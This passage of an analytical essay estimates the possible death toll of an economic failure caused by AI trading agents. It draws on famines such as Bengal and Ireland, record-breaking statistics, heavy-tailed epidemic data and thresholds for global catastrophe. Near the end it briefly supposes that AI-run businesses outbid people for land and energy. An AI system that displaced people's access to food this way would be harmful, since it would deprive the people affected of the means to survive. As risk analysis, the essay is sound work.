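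These figures depend heavily on which events one counts. De Waal attributes 36 of the famines mainly to armed conflict, 16 to weather or other natural causes, 11 to government policy and 5 to genocide. He has no category for market panics. Of the cases examined so far, Bangladesh comes closest to passing the three tests for a deadly emergent failure, and Bengal and Russia pass them in part.

| Events counted | n | Chance that the next is the deadliest (%) | Chance that one of the next 20 is (%) |
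|---|---|---|---|
| All great famines since 1870 | 68 | 1.4 | 23 |
| Those triggered by nature or policy | 27 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Bangladesh, Bengal and Russia | 3 | 25 | 87 |
| Deadly economic failures among AI agents | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The 25 percent figure is probably too high. Bangladesh, Bengal and Russia are well known because so many people died there, and there must have been smaller emergent failures that nobody studied. Counting those would raise n without changing the highest death toll. The last row is true but useless, because the first event of any kind is always the deadliest so far.

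The highest past death toll also depends on which events are counted. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* puts the toll of China's famine at 36 million, but that famine fails the test of dispersed decisions. Without it, the highest toll among the emergent or partly emergent cases is Bengal's two million, which a future failure could exceed much more easily.

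The formula also fails if conditions change between events. Wergen reviews models in which the distribution drifts upwards over time or grows wider, and gives an exact result for a drifting Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. Suppose the logarithms of the death tolls follow that curve, with a scale of 1, and that the typical toll is multiplied by e^c from each event to the next. The chance that the next event sets a record is then

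(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−(n+1)c))

With 68 past famines and no drift, the chance that the next one has the highest toll yet is 1.4 percent. If tolls typically rise by about 5 percent from one famine to the next (c = 0.05), the chance is 5 percent. If they fall by about 5 percent, it is roughly 1 in 600. Famine tolls differ by factors of a hundred or more, so a 5 percent drift would be very hard to detect. For AI agents, nobody even knows whether tolls would drift up or down.

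### How far a record can be exceeded

The formula gives the chance of a new record but not its size. For many quantities this hardly matters. If a man joins a group of 72 men and turns out to be the tallest, he will probably be only a few centimetres taller than the next tallest.

Death tolls tend to be heavy-tailed, which means a few enormous events account for much of the total. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. By their figures, the Black Death alone caused nearly two-fifths of all the deaths.

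An average of past tolls is likely to understate the danger from such events, because the sample may not include the worst that could occur. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the true average at 7 million deaths. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports a similar result for 565 armed conflicts, with a true average at least 1.5 times the recorded one. Cirillo and Taleb recognize no firm maximum except the population of the world.

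In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) doubts that the evidence is so clear. Cirillo and Taleb's result implies a power law, in which the chance of a toll above x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Corral found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve, fits the data equally well. It makes the most extreme tolls much less likely. He also notes that the list must be very incomplete, since the Black Death is its only epidemic between 735 and 1485.

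Corral's fitted values can be used to work out what would follow if a new epidemic killed more people than the Black Death.

| Distribution | Chance that it kills at least twice as many (%) | Chance that it kills at least ten times as many (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (α = 0.344) | 79 | 45 |
| Log-normal | 59 | 15 |

Under either distribution, an epidemic that broke the record would probably break it by a wide margin. The estimated chance of a catastrophe ten times as large depends heavily on which distribution is used, but neither makes the old record an upper limit.

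Famines may follow a similar pattern. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* reports that a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The foundation estimates that great famines since 1870 have killed about 140 million people, and the Chinese famine accounts for about a fifth of those deaths. Death tolls from emergent failures could plausibly have heavy tails too, because panic buying spreads from one household to the next, much as an infection does. But this is only an analogy, and there are too few emergent failures to test it by fitting a curve to their death tolls.

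### What the old tolls would mean for eight billion people

The worst case looks very different depending on whether one carries over the number of deaths or the share of the population that died.

| Scale | Share of the world's population (%) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal's toll, unchanged | 0.03 | 2.1 million |
| Bengal's share | 3.5 to 5 | 280 to 400 million |
| Ireland's share | 12 | About 940 million |

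Cirillo and Taleb scale past tolls differently, by the share of the world's population that died. The Antonine plague of 165–180 killed about 3.7 percent of everyone alive, which would be 283 million people today. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1943, so by this method Bengal's 2.1 million deaths correspond to about 7 million now. Depending on the method, the same famine can therefore support a figure anywhere between 2 million and 400 million.

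Corral questions such scaling, asking why the plague of Athens should be compared with the population of the world rather than that of Greece, and why tolls should grow in proportion to population at all. Using local populations is also a problem, because the worst share on record rises as the place gets smaller. Ó Gráda mentions a 1931 famine that killed up to a third of the people of Niger. A third of the world's population would be 2.7 billion deaths. If everyone in some village once starved to death, the same method would predict human extinction.

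Applying a local share to the world assumes that every region fails at once and that nobody outside can send relief. Let f be the fraction of the world's people who live in regions that fail, s the share of them who would die without further help, and r the fraction of those deaths that outside relief prevents. The toll is then

8 billion × f × s × (1 − r)

The table assumes that a failure affects the whole world (f = 1) and that relief prevents no deaths (r = 0). If the failure affected a tenth of the world and relief prevented half the deaths, Bengal's death rate of 3.5 percent would mean 14 million deaths instead of 280 million, still nearly seven times as many as in Bengal.

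It is hard to see how an economic failure could make f equal to 1. The usual example of a famine everywhere at once is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people in this way, although other researchers expect much less smoke. A market panic wouldn't block sunlight, so most of the food would still exist, and governments could buy or seize it and hand it out.

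Partial versions are more realistic. The current El Niño, a Pacific warming that disrupts weather in many places, is threatening harvests in southern Africa, Central America and Uganda at once, according to the FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (27 November 2026). Relief agencies then have to divide their money among several emergencies.

A global failure could also kill a larger share of the population than a local one. In Ireland, 12 percent of the people died even though the country could import maize and many people could emigrate. If every country were in the same position, none could supply the maize or take in the emigrants.

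### Reasons to expect a lower toll

Most people now have much more to fall back on than a labourer in Bengal did. De Waal found that every famine triggered by a natural calamity since 1870 struck a country with a GDP per head below about $1,100, in 2011 dollars. Almost every country has since passed that level, and he names Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen as the exceptions. According to the World Peace Foundation, the last country to suffer a great famine while not at war was North Korea in the 1990s.

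The foundation concludes that countries with a GDP per head above $1,100 are no longer vulnerable to great famines caused by climatic or economic shocks. The evidence that this holds for economic shocks is thin, because the cut-off comes from 16 famines with natural triggers. The cut-off is the income of the richest country among those 16, so if nothing else had changed, the next such famine would have a 1 in 17 chance of striking a richer country. GDP per head is also an average, so it could stay high while AI reduced the wages of people who own nothing.

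Even so, famine deaths have fallen sharply over the long run. The World Peace Foundation estimates that great famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The yearly average fell from 1.3 million to about 170,000 while the world's population grew. Our World in Data credits larger harvests, better health care, trade, transport and emergency aid, along with less war and more democracy. When a drought like that of the 1870s struck northern China again in the 1920s, about half a million people died instead of 9 to 13 million, partly because better transport brought relief quickly. Our World in Data considers famines as catastrophic as those of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries unlikely to return.

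Famines still killed over a million people between 2020 and 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. In November 2026, the FAO and the World Food Programme listed 16 hunger hotspots, up from 13 in June, and warned of a risk of famine in parts of Sudan and South Sudan. Funding for food aid in the five worst hotspots fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. Conflict is a main cause in all five, so these crises are weak evidence about how markets behave. But the victims of a deadly economic failure would need the same relief agencies, which have less money than they did four years ago.

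### Reasons to expect a higher toll

Software can move prices much faster than people can. The price of rice in Calcutta took twenty months to rise fivefold, and AI agents might cause a similar rise in an afternoon. The rise would be deadly only if it lasted, but a government that had no warning would start its relief effort later, and ships would still take weeks or months to deliver the grain.

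Shared models and wider reach increase f, the fraction of the world affected. If buyers on several continents relied on the same few AI systems, one bad forecast could affect all of them at once. The usual suppliers of a region with a shortage would then be holding back grain too. The experiments on sharing scarce resources make this kind of crowding plausible, but they can't be used to estimate f.

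The case for a lower death toll draws on 150 years of famines, so it has much better evidence than the case for a higher one, which is mostly extrapolation. That supports a low estimate of the likely harm, but it doesn't set an upper limit, because the long decline in famine deaths took place in economies that people ran.

### Global catastrophe and extinction

Researchers who study extreme risks have proposed several thresholds for a global catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set theirs at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10 percent of the world's population, now about 800 million people.

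A repeat of Bengal's toll would be well below 10 million deaths. But a failure that killed the same share of people as Bengal's did would pass 10 million if it affected about 290 million people, fewer than live in the United States. Of the three scales, only Ireland's share would reach 10 percent of the world's population, and only if every country failed as badly as Ireland did.

The $10 trillion threshold is much easier to reach, so an economic failure could count as a global catastrophe without killing anyone. Laeven and Valencia's median loss for a banking crisis in a rich country is about 32 percent of a year's GDP, which would be nearly $10 trillion in the United States today.

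Grey and Segerie call an AI risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population, whether or not those people die, and recovery is still possible. The Bengal famine seriously affected about a tenth of the province's population, so similar harm to the same share of the world's population would just meet that threshold.

None of the cases comes close to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. If the same share of people died worldwide as died in Ireland's famine, about 7 billion would survive.

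A long record can sometimes be used to estimate an upper limit on the probability of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. The estimate is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, which is reasonable because asteroids are presumably no more common than they used to be. Baum cautions that the estimate doesn't account for the weaknesses of modern civilization. Large numbers of AI agents have been trading and working for only a few years, so their record is too short to support a similar estimate.

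The mechanism of the Bengal famine gives a better reason to think that a similar failure would stop short of extinction. The rice that labourers could not afford went mostly to other people, who ate it and survived. A famine caused by unequal buying power normally spares the people who can still buy food. That reasoning would not apply if AI-run businesses outbid nearly everyone for land and energy, because those businesses would have no use for food.
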